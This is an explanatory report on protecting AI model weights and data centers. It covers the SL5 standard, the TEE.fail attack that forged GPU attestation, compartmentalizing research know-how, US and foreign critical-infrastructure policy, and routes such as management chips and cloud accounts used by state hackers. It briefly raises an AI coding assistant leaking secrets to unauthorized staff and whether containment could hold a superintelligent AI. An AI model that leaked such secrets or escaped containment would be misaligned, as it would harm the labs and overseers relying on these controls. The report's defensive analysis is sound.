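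**Poisoned data.** An air gap does not keep out poisoned data, because the lab still has to bring in data from outside. The standard treats everything a model might process, including code and images, as possibly malicious. New material stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. The lab also records which software version screened each item so that it can rescreen them when detection improves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so this control depends on research that may not succeed.

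**Altered hardware.** A state may tamper with a part before it reaches the data center. The lab has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, pass security terms down to their subcontractors, and inspect critical parts with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. It also tests a sample of its AI chips to check that their security features work.

Testing only a sample of chips is poor protection against targeted tampering. If a spy alters 10 of 10,000 chips and the lab tests 100 at random, the lab has only about a 10% chance of finding an altered chip, even if the test recognizes every one it examines. Changes made during manufacturing are the most dangerous, since they can bypass every other protection. The federal government has a program of trusted chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

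**Recruited or planted staff.** The standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill out a long disclosure form modeled on the one for federal security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews them and their references. It rescreens employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts, and from the fourth they must also give notice of travel. Those at the fifth also accept restrictions that apply even after they leave the company.

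A company can use only information that private employers may lawfully obtain. According to the paper, this is probably not enough to find a state's agents, and labs may need help from the government or new legal powers. The paper adds that a lab might not be able to do all the required monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

Several rules in the standard are meant to stop anyone from acting alone. Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. Any sensitive operation on the weights needs two approvals, one of them from someone at the fifth level. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. A spy then has to recruit two people instead of one, which is harder and riskier.

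The standard is weakest on verification. The company's own security chief or the site manager certifies that the building meets the rules. The standard itself lists this as an open question. SL5 is expensive and inconvenient, so a company that certifies itself has a strong incentive to interpret the rules generously. Certification by an outside inspector would be much more credible.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

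Most leading labs rent computers in other companies' buildings, where they cannot enforce rules about rooms and staff. Confidential computing is meant to let them trust a machine without trusting the company that runs it. The hardware sets up an isolated area and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never has.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on AI servers. The main processor starts the customer's software in encrypted memory, and the GPUs start in a confidential mode. All links between the chips are encrypted. The hardware then measures the loaded software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer can check this signed report remotely, a step called attestation. The GPUs release the session keys only after the checks succeed, and a developer can wait until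 then to send the weights.

This is strong protection against a hacker who has taken over the operator's software, but it is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine, because the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to reach that memory.

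Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used secondhand parts costing less than $1,000 to observe servers' memory traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and until recently specialists could argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and a large budget. The memory encryption on these servers always turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text, and the researchers used those repetitions to recover secret keys. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, they could sign false attestation reports, run AI workloads without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's check. They also extracted keys from a protected system on AMD's newest server processors.

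A hobbyist with $1,000, RAND's lowest grade of attacker, could not have carried out this attack on a data center. The researchers had physical access to the server and also controlled its operating system. A burglar would not have either for long, but a dishonest operator, or a spy working as a technician with administrator rights, might have both. A lab renting computers most wants to guard against these people, and attestation gives it little assurance because a forged report looks exactly like a real one.

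The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. In October 2025, AMD announced that it would offer no countermeasure because physical attacks fall outside what the product is supposed to stop (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel (2025) took the same position, as it had on two similar attacks against servers with an older type of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it cannot repair the encryption on existing processors with an update. Some attacks do not even require physical access. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, a 2026 attack extracted a root secret from an earlier AMD server processor using software alone.

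Some users have responded by checking where a processor is as well as what it runs, or by accepting only specific processors that they know are in secure buildings. Both approaches make guards and locks essential again. Confidential computing is still useful in a well-guarded building, but it cannot make up for poor physical security.

The SL5 standard calls for both strong buildings and better chips. An AI chip would have to control access to its own memory. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for this, so they inherit its weaknesses. The chips would also have to resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted, perhaps by erasing it when they detect an attack, and prevent an intruder from combining permitted operations to leak data. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC meets some of these requirements without relying on the main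 processor, but it is unclear whether manufacturers will sell such chips in time.

Other specialists also want more work on these chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamperproof hardware module for model weights eighth. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, which suggests these experts did not expect technology alone to solve the problem.

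### Know-how that does not fit in an enclave

A lab that secures its model weights can still lose the techniques used to produce them. RAND's July 2026 study of these techniques, which it calls algorithmic insights, found that a company generally cannot isolate them in a single file. The most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. For example, the attention mechanism behind today's language models is compact enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a conversation.

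Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and interviewed eight people. Of the 44 attack vectors they list, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones, mostly about watching and listening, include drawing an employee into revealing conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The experts worried most about human sources. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

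Another risk is that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase may reveal a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it.

Each of the five levels for protecting insights addresses the same grade of attacker as the corresponding level for weights and builds on that level's protections.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
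| 1 | Monitoring of important computers, private AI systems for internal tests | Small |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| 3 | Formal secrecy labels, separate compartments for different research, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Air-gapped networks, soundproof rooms, travel rules, mandatory vacations to expose irregularities | Large |
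| 5 | No remote work, no one with access to two top compartments, possibly living quarters on site | Severe |

The central idea is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that nobody has all of it. RAND's approach conflicts with the views of Thiergart, the SL5 standard's lead author. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. Her objection is much stronger for insights than for weights, because researchers make progress by combining one another's ideas, while few people need to handle the weights file directly.

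RAND leaves open whether the protection is worth that price. It says a lab could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. The drawback is that a stolen insight can stay useful longer than a stolen model, which goes out of date. A rival with enough chips and engineers can apply a better training method to every model it builds afterward.

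The workshop participants also disagreed about physical measures such as shielded and soundproof rooms. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts have probably seen attacks that never became public, but they are also used to working in such rooms. The disagreement also matters for the SL5 standard, because shielding has to go into the building years before anyone can know whether it was necessary.

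### Objections to the plan

Some experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 standard claims only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations. Thiergart conceded in her talk that no containment could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but she argued that strong security would gain time and make attacks far more expensive.

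Making attacks harder would stop many of them, because even the most capable states can carry out only a handful of operations at the highest level. It is less likely to protect the world's leading model, since a state might well use one of those few operations on it. The best protection for that model is the physical limit on outgoing data, provided that nobody has tampered with the hardware that enforces it.

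Money is another obstacle. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's report on weights, estimated that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure seems to cover entire facilities, and large AI data centers already cost about that much, so the extra cost of security is unclear. The SL5 standard gives no estimate. Nevo argues that companies will not pay enough on their own, because they bear only part of the harm and fear falling behind less careful rivals. For example, if a foreign state plants a back door for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. The essay therefore proposes that the government own the sites and run them in partnership with companies.

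Labs may worry more about slower research than about the cost. Nevo and the task force both answer that labs should prepare now and impose the strictest rules only when they need them. To limit the disruption, the standard also lets researchers test code freely in confined environments outside the enclaves and work from a Red Zone in a city such as San Francisco. Thiergart had observed that top engineers would not move to a data center in the desert, that government clearances take too long, and that labs depend on many foreign employees they cannot replace.

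Waiting is also risky, because a lab that is slow to recognize how valuable its model has become may have it stolen during the six months it takes to switch to a secure network. The lab might also carry an undetected intruder's software into the new network. Offices outside the data center are another weak point. The paper leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices.

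The proponents largely accept the objection about existing buildings. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could run the most advanced AI at full capacity while defending it against the most capable states, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs cannot add the necessary protections at short notice. But neither rules out converting part of a site. Red Zones can share a building with ordinary areas, and the draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or only a room or rack. If a room is enough, a company could put an enclave in a new hall on an existing campus, but if it needs a whole building, many of the sites now under construction will never qualify.

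A small pilot could show how much the rules slow people down before anyone spends billions on a building. Nevo proposed that the government first study which sites it could convert, then build small facilities that run finished models but do not train large ones, and only then move to full scale. In 2026, IFP, the Washington think tank that published the essay, also recommended testing guidelines for protecting weights in a government facility.

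### What the labs have said about their own security

Little public information exists about the labs' security levels, and much of it dates from 2025. In May of that year, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were far behind. She stressed that this was her own impression and that the labs had not published their levels.

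In the plans they had published by then, labs committed to much less than SL5. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, according to Nevo. That level is not meant to stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. Nevo also found that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since, and a lab's actual defenses may be stronger or weaker than its plan.

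## April to September 2026: Whether data centers should be critical infrastructure

The SL5 standard would protect only the sites of companies that choose to adopt it. In April 2026 a House subcommittee asked who in the federal government is responsible for the security of data centers in general. One proposal is to make data centers the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Most of the debate since then has been about keeping data centers running, and the theft of model weights has come up only occasionally.

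### The hearing of April 29

The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee met eight weeks after Iranian drones first hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Its chairman, Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk, working with industry or leading the response to an attack, CyberScoop reported.

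On paper, CISA is in charge, because it oversees both of the sectors that data centers partly belong to, communications and information technology. But the Energy Department oversees the power sector, and the Environmental Protection Agency oversees water. If saboteurs stopped a data center by wrecking a substation, at least two agencies would be involved in the response, and it is unclear which would lead. Ogles's complaint is fair if it is about the whole facility and everything it depends on.

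The witnesses took up the idea of a separate data center sector when Representatives Vince Fong, a California Republican, and LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about federal protection of these sites. None of the four had asked for one in their written testimony.

Montgomery suggested a single sector for data centers and cloud providers, because the same companies often own both. Samuel Visner, who chairs the board of a group in which space companies share threat warnings, agreed and called it "absolutely necessary" to treat data centers as critical infrastructure. His written statement (Visner 2026) was almost entirely about satellites.

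Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group for broadband companies, saw a benefit in having data centers "work together as a unique coordinating council". A coordinating council is a forum where companies in one industry agree on what to tell the government. It could exist without a new sector, so Mayer was asking for less than Montgomery was.

The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, runs the IT-ISAC, a private organization where technology companies share information about threats. News reports disagree about his position. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that all four witnesses said yes when Fong asked whether Congress should copy the United Kingdom, where data centers, space and telecommunications are separate sectors. CyberScoop wrote that Algeier gave no opinion on a separate designation. Both quote him as saying that data centers are already part of the critical infrastructure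 discussions, which suggests he may be content with the current arrangement.

### Montgomery's six recommendations

Montgomery gave the subcommittee the most detailed program. Only the fifth of his recommendations is specifically about data centers.

| What Congress should do | Montgomery's reason |
|---|---|
| Fund CISA fully and require a study of how many people it needs | The White House proposed a cut of more than $700 million for 2027, which would leave just over $2 billion |
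| Ask DHS when it will replace the confidential forum it closed in March 2025 | DHS had given no concrete news since January |
| Press the White House to nominate a CISA director | CISA had gone 15 months without a Senate-confirmed director, and the nominee had just withdrawn |
| Make space systems a sector, with NASA in charge | Responsibility is scattered among several agencies |
| Require CISA to explain how it separates communications from information technology, and where data centers and cloud services fit | The public plans for these sectors are about a decade old |
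| Require new sector plans and a new national plan every two years | The last final version of the national plan dates from 2013 |

Montgomery was willing to recommend in writing a new sector for space, but for data centers he asked only for an explanation. Asking for an explanation first seems right, because Congress can hardly judge what a new sector would add until CISA shows what it does for data centers under the two existing sectors. CISA gave congressional auditors an updated plan for the communications sector in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find it online.

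DHS has since acted on the second recommendation. On July 1 it launched a replacement forum, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience-Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). CISA runs the forum and appoints its members from companies, trade associations, and state and local governments. CyberScoop lists four types of council, which cover the existing sectors, threats that cut across sectors, particular industries, and regions.

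An industry council for data centers would give Mayer nearly everything he asked for. CISA could create one without waiting for the president or Congress to add a sector.

### What a seventeenth sector would change

The president sets the list of critical infrastructure sectors. The 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, kept the existing 16, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. A president can therefore add a sector by amending the memorandum, and Congress could add one by law. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* reported that the Trump administration was reconsidering NSM-22 and expected to update it in May 2026. There were still 16 sectors in August.

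According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the government can provide companies in a designated sector with security software, up-to-date threat intelligence, and help responding to incidents and staying in operation, often for free. Designation also affects which industries agencies help first when resources are short.

Data center operators should already qualify for much of this, since they belong to two critical infrastructure sectors. A separate sector would mainly bring them more attention, through a council, a risk plan and CISA staff who know the industry. That could help in an emergency, when officials need to know whom to call and which hospitals or banks depend on the failed site.

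Designation would not require any operator to hire guards or encrypt files. The sectors are voluntary partnerships, and the binding security rules in some industries, including electricity, come from those industries' own regulators and laws. The one new duty in prospect, CISA's incident reporting rule, sets no minimum level of security, as CSIS points out. The American Security Project therefore overstates the case for designation when it says that NSM-22 triggers security standards and resilience requirements, and that each sector's agency has the authority to set minimum security requirements.

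The legal definition also covers outages better than theft, because it depends on the harm from a system's "incapacity or destruction", and stealing a model by copying it causes neither. An agency that ranked data centers by the harm a shutdown would cause could give low priority to a small research site that holds a very valuable unreleased model.

In August, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed addressing both problems by designating AI as a whole, including model weights, data centers and chips, as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for cyber threats. They argue that many industries now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread through several sectors at once.

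CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, takes a narrower view. In GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as a product of infrastructure and says only that the things behind it, such as data centers, are "probably critical". He also wants CISA to focus less on whole sectors and more on the systems whose loss would do the most damage. If CISA does this, operators may care more about whether it has identified their data centers as critical than about which sector they belong to.

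Two former officials who expect the government to designate at least parts of the AI industry as critical infrastructure described possible problems to CyberScoop. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at DHS, predicted that agencies would fight over who leads, because they all have to agree on the choice and the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. The campaign for a space sector has run into the same problem. Hayden also noted that ANCHOR-CI allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors, which would avoid that dispute. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management center, warned that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function, so copying their structure does little to guarantee that a new sector would work well.

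### Britain and Singapore

The United Kingdom has already done what Fong asked about, designating data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues. New duties for operators would come from a separate measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was still debating more than two years later.

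Under the bill, a data center operator would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the operator would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them, and keep them informed. In the United States, customers mostly depend on their contracts for such warnings.

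The British duty to report would also cover significant incidents that affect a system's security without interrupting service. That could include the theft of a model, which American state breach laws would probably not cover.

The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on December 7. The law firm Gowling WLG expects the duties to start some time after the bill passes, through further regulations and new codes of practice, so that operators have time to prepare. In October the government also added a provision to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, and that provision will need further regulations too, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

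Singapore went straight to licensing when its parliament passed a law on October 7 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to hold a license, as Lee reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. This is the strictest of the three countries' approaches, and it is much easier to carry out with fewer than 50 sites to supervise than with the more than 3,000 in the United States. An American licensing law could be limited to the largest sites, but the testimony included no such proposal.

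### H.R. 8711, clause by clause

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who represents part of Northern Virginia, introduced a much more modest bill on May 7, the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*, or H.R. 8711 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its operative part is one long sentence that would give CISA several tasks.

CISA would have 180 days from enactment to finish all of them, working with the Defense Department "as appropriate". If the bill became law on the last day of this Congress, January 3, 2027, the work would be due on July 2.

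The bill would require CISA to identify the data centers that the government should treat as critical infrastructure. It uses the general definition from 2001 and adds no criteria of its own, such as a site's size or the customers it serves.

DHS has made such lists before, and the Congressional Research Service describes how hard they are to make. From 2009, DHS judged candidates by the deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and harm to national security that their failure might cause. Some states declined to nominate assets because they couldn't model the effects of a failure. Few people work in a data center, so it would qualify mainly on economic loss or national security. Both depend on what its computers are used for. The operator may not fully know this, and CISA usually knows even less.

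CISA would also have to decide what counts as one site. On an early DHS list, San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as a single asset, while New York City entered subway stations separately. A campus with ten data halls and a shared substation could likewise be counted as one site or several.

CISA would have to consider the security of the power and water supply to the critical sites, particularly above-ground transmission lines and substations. Subramanyam argues in Dogwood's *Loudoun’s data centers could be a target* that overhead lines are easier to sabotage, especially where many data centers stand close together. Loudoun County, in his district, has more than 200.

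He favors burying the lines, but the bill could not order that. When residents near one planned line in Loudoun asked for burial, the utility, Dominion Energy, said this would cost too much and take too long, and Virginia's regulator backed the company. CISA's advice might strengthen the residents' case next time, but the state would still decide. It is also odd that a bill so concerned with power lines names the Defense Department as a partner but not the Energy Department.

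CISA would have to consider the implications of data centers for neighboring communities. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam said that some constituents live within 100 feet of one, according to his office. This clause seems to apply to any data center near homes, whether or not CISA considers it critical. That makes sense, since attackers may choose a data center that CISA left off its list.

Finally, CISA would send Congress a strategy, with recommendations, for protecting those communities and for defending data centers from "external breaches from malefactors". This is the bill's weakest wording, though a committee could fix it in a few words. "External" seems to leave out disloyal employees, and "malefactors" leaves out storms, failed equipment and mistakes like the one behind Amazon's outage in October 2025. "Breaches" describes a hacker or burglar better than a drone, even though Subramanyam cited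 the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East as reasons for the bill.

The bill takes its definition of a data center from a section of a 2007 energy law (42 U.S.C. 17112(a)) that was meant to save electricity. The definition covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information and uses environmental controls, such as cooling, to keep that equipment working. The facility can be part of a larger building and has no minimum size, so a bank's server room qualifies as well as a campus that trains AI models. This breadth does little harm in the bill because CISA would identify the critical sites. It would cause serious problems if Congress later attached duties to the same definition, because the operators of thousands of small server rooms would have to comply.

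H.R. 8711 itself would impose no duties on operators, who could ignore both the list and the strategy. It provides no money. It does not mention AI, model weights or training data, so CISA could meet every requirement without addressing model theft. It also requires the strategy only once. More than 1,500 data centers are in development, so the list would soon be out of date.

The bill has been in the House Homeland Security Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee since May 7. It lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress enacts it before then.

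### Subramanyam's September package

On September 8 Subramanyam presented H.R. 8711 again, as one of four bills in a "National Data Center Plan". Two of the others have little to do with security. The Data Center Fair Share Act would make large electricity users pay for the grid upgrades they need, and the Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) would standardize how data centers measure their energy and water use.

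The fourth bill, the Responsible Data Center Siting Act, would have the Energy Department write best practices for choosing sites. The department would have to consider national security, along with noise, jobs and tax revenue. Location largely determines how exposed a site is, because it affects how much room there is for a fence and how far away the police are.

*Rep. Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, 2026) says in its summary that the package would have data centers evaluate their effects on national security before construction, but its description of the siting bill mentions only best practices, a weaker measure. Best practices would not bind the county boards that approve most projects, though a board could cite them to refuse a badly placed site.

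The siting bill has also only been introduced. All six cosponsors that Subramanyam's office names are Democrats, and Republicans control the House until the new Congress begins. Subramanyam had hoped to pass H.R. 9372 by the end of the summer but was still promoting it in September.

### Federal baselines and what they might cost

The American Security Project proposed requirements in June. Like Montgomery, it wants a new critical infrastructure sector, but only for the largest AI data centers. It recommends defining those by the 100-megawatt threshold in President Trump's July 2025 order on permits.

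CISA and NIST would then publish minimum cybersecurity standards, which would be stricter for sensitive work, for large sites, and for sites whose failure would affect a power or water system that others rely on. The paper also calls for federal baselines for physical security but doesn't say what they should contain. It doesn't explain who would enforce either set. Enforcement would probably require Congress to give an agency the power to inspect sites and impose fines.

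Another recommendation would address the gap Ogles described. The agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and AI data centers would form a permanent group led by CISA, map how these systems depend on one another, and hold joint exercises in which a friendly team attacks the systems. Failures can spread from data centers to the infrastructure they rely on, as well as the other way around. The paper reports that data centers have unexpectedly disconnected from the grids serving Texas and the eastern United States, and that grid operators had to change how they plan for such large customers.

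The paper's cost estimates through 2030, $500 billion for computing capacity and $2 billion for defenses, are its least convincing part. The paper shows no calculation for either figure. It cites an article by the consulting firm Bain on the commercial question of how to meet demand for AI computing for the $500 billion, and a property adviser's guide to data center construction costs for the $2 billion.

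The $2 billion looks too low. Divided among 3,000 data centers over four years, it comes to about $170,000 per site per year, roughly the wages for one guard post staffed around the clock at $20 an hour. If only 200 large sites shared it, each would get $10 million over the four years. That might pay for better fences, walls around outdoor equipment and more monitoring, but it could not pay for protection against the most capable states. The estimate for SL5 data centers was tens of billions of dollars.

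The paper suggests that Congress could pass H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, if the president does not create the sector. But the paper describes the bill as extending the Defense Production Act to certain AI infrastructure projects, not as creating a sector. The Defense Production Act lets the president put national defense orders ahead of others, so the bill could help a data center get scarce electrical equipment sooner, but it would not set a security baseline. H.R. 5927 had not passed when the paper appeared.

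### Do the existing bodies already do this?

Algeier's remark at the hearing suggests the simplest objection, that a new sector might only duplicate meetings the same people already attend. The IT-ISAC already has data center companies as members and a special interest group for them. Mayer and Algeier both put more emphasis on asking Congress for a long-term renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about threats.

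The reply is that a private group cannot do the government's part. According to Algeier's written testimony, the sector councils had not met with their federal agencies in over a year. The CISA team studying the effects of data center failures had wanted to meet the special interest group, but the shutdown prevented it. The existing bodies were ready to help, and a seventeenth sector would have had the same difficulty getting federal agencies to meet with it.

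Algeier also complained that the government tends to write a solution first and then give industry a short time to comment. In 2012 an industry council studied which partnerships had worked, and one of its lessons was to bring companies in at the "blank page" stage. H.R. 8711 does not require CISA to consult operators, although they know best which of their sites matter and to whom. CISA could still consult them, but it would have to start almost immediately to finish within 180 days.

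### CISA's capacity

CISA may not have enough staff to take on another sector. The proposed 2027 budget would halve its risk management work and cut $58 million, or 65%, from the division that works with companies and local governments. According to Montgomery, press reports had already put that division's staff losses at up to 95%. In 2021, before the cuts, congressional auditors found that CISA had never assessed whether its help to the communications sector was effective, and it still had not done so by April 2026.

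Supporters of designation can answer that in September CISA was about to fill hundreds of vacancies, and that Congress does not simply accept the president's budget. The year before, the White House had proposed about $2.3 billion for the agency, while congressional appropriators were moving toward $2.6 billion. The American Security Project's proposal for a new sector also calls for more money and staff for CISA.

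If Congress passed H.R. 8711 alone, CISA would have to reassign staff from other sectors for six months to write the strategy. A list of critical sites might justify that, because it would show a depleted agency where to concentrate. A full sector would be a permanent commitment, with a plan to maintain and a council to run, and is hard to justify before the new staff arrive.

### A list of targets

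A public list of the country's most important data centers would also help anyone who wanted to attack them. H.R. 8711 doesn't require CISA to publish its list or keep it secret, and the strategy that goes to Congress might reveal which sites are on it.

The government has kept this kind of list secret before. The list of priority assets that Congress ordered in 2007 is classified, and NSM-22 provides for a list of especially important organizations that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes as non-public. A committee could add a sentence to H.R. 8711 that puts the site list in a classified annex. Secrecy would give only limited protection, because a large data center is impossible to hide and local permits often identify it. The information worth protecting is what each building is used for, such as running a hospital network or storing old photographs, because outsiders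 can't easily see that.

Secrecy would fit poorly with the bill's aim of protecting neighbors, because people who live 100 feet from a data center would not learn whether CISA considers it critical. Neither would the local fire department, unless someone arranged to tell it. CISA could address this by giving emergency services the names of sites in their area and publishing safety advice for all data centers near homes.

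## April to December 2026: Cyberattacks on data centers and the use of AI in them

Hackers can attack a data center without knowing where it is, so keeping a list of important sites secret does little to stop them. They need only one system that accepts outside connections, and a large data center has many. In 2026, AI made finding such systems faster and cheaper. By December, American and British agencies were warning of a rise in attacks, but the American agencies described the victims only as government bodies and critical infrastructure organizations.

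### Five ways into the systems

An attacker who reaches a site's operational technology, such as the cooling controls, can mainly cause disruption. Turning off the chillers can stop every chip in the hall, though it reveals nothing about a model. Montgomery told Congress that the FBI and other agencies had warned in April 2026 of Iranian attacks on industrial control systems that caused "operational disruption and financial loss". He did not mention any data centers among the victims.

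Technicians can restart or reinstall a server remotely through its baseboard management controller, the kind of chip that worried Harris and Harris. An intruder who controls this chip can shut the server down, alter its startup software, or start it in a way that gives access to its drives. The intruder can therefore cause all three harms, although encrypted drives make theft harder. Attackers have exploited at least one flaw in the software that runs on these chips. The flaw, in AMI's widely used MegaRAC, let them skip the login, and CISA added it to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025.

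A developer that rents servers manages them through administration accounts with the cloud company. An attacker who takes over a powerful account can often copy stored files, grant access to others or delete everything, so this may be the quickest way to steal the model weights. The Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key did not have to enter a building. Many accounts are used by programs rather than people. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers hijack these accounts because the activity looks like normal business. It recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire quickly and permit only specific tasks.

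Suppliers' software is mainly a route to tampering, because the operator installs it willingly and gives it access to other systems. A malicious PyTorch component reached AI developers this way in 2022. Once running, such code can also steal files or shut machines down. A federal task force on supply chains for communications and information technology, which CISA co-chaired with industry, expired in January 2026. According to Montgomery, in April it was still waiting for DHS to act.

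Firms that service chillers, generators and other equipment often log in remotely. An attacker who gains their access can most directly disrupt operations, because it opens the control systems, but can also steal data, as in the Target case, if the building's network connects to the one that holds the data. The person using a maintenance connection may also be an impostor. Montgomery testified that North Korean operatives have got into Fortune 500 companies by using stolen identities and posing as IT workers.

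Bloomberg Government reported in April that the FBI has increased its contact with data center operators about digital and physical threats. Data center companies in the IT-ISAC regularly talk to the bureau's office in Northern Virginia.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Two Chinese hacking campaigns come up in almost every discussion of data center security. Volt Typhoon prepares for disruption, and Salt Typhoon spies.

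In February 2024, American agencies and their foreign partners described the first campaign, by the group Volt Typhoon, in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had entered the office and business networks of organizations mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The hackers stole passwords but showed little interest in other data. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to move from those networks into operational technology and disrupt it during a crisis or war.

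The group usually enters through an internet-facing device such as a router or firewall, then looks for an administrator's password. Its members then log in as employees would and use tools already on the system, which leaves little unusual software to detect. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. They kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one case they had reached a control system and could have reached another.

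The agencies did not name data centers among Volt Typhoon's victims, but they gave manipulating heating and cooling in server rooms as an example of what the group could do with this kind of access. Data centers are also exposed because they buy electricity and water from two of the sectors the group entered. Some of the victims were small organizations with weak defenses that provided critical services to larger ones, so even a well-defended data center could depend on a vulnerable utility.

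Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine telephone and internet companies in the United States, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, and stole recordings of calls between senior officials, according to Montgomery. CISA (2025) reported that hackers whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's were exploiting telecommunications companies' large routers and had also kept access to government, transportation, lodging and defense networks. ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’* adds that the group spent most of 2024 inside the network of one state's National Guard.

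Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025) reports that CISA believed Salt Typhoon might also have compromised Digital Realty, one of the world's largest colocation companies. Digital Realty has more than 300 data centers and lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its clients. The claim about the possible breach comes from one anonymous person and remains unconfirmed. CISA declined to comment, and the company did not respond.

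Even if the claim is right, the hackers may not have entered the tenants' servers, because a landlord's own network is normally separate from them. In Defense One, S&P Global analyst Eric Hanselman described the added risk as the ability to watch traffic that stays off the public internet, such as files moving from a rented hall to a cloud service. Companies may protect that traffic less carefully. If a developer sent unencrypted checkpoints over such a link, an attacker could steal them without touching the developer's machines. The SL5 standard's rules on cables and double encryption address this danger.

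The full list of victims may never be known. The article's anonymous sources described CISA and FBI lists that did not match. One source said lawyers for two large telecommunications companies had told incident-response staff not to look for signs of the group. DHS also disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, while it was still investigating the campaign.

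### How far one fault spread in October 2025

Amazon published a detailed account of its outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, in which one small fault, rather than an attack, stopped services that had no obvious connection to it.

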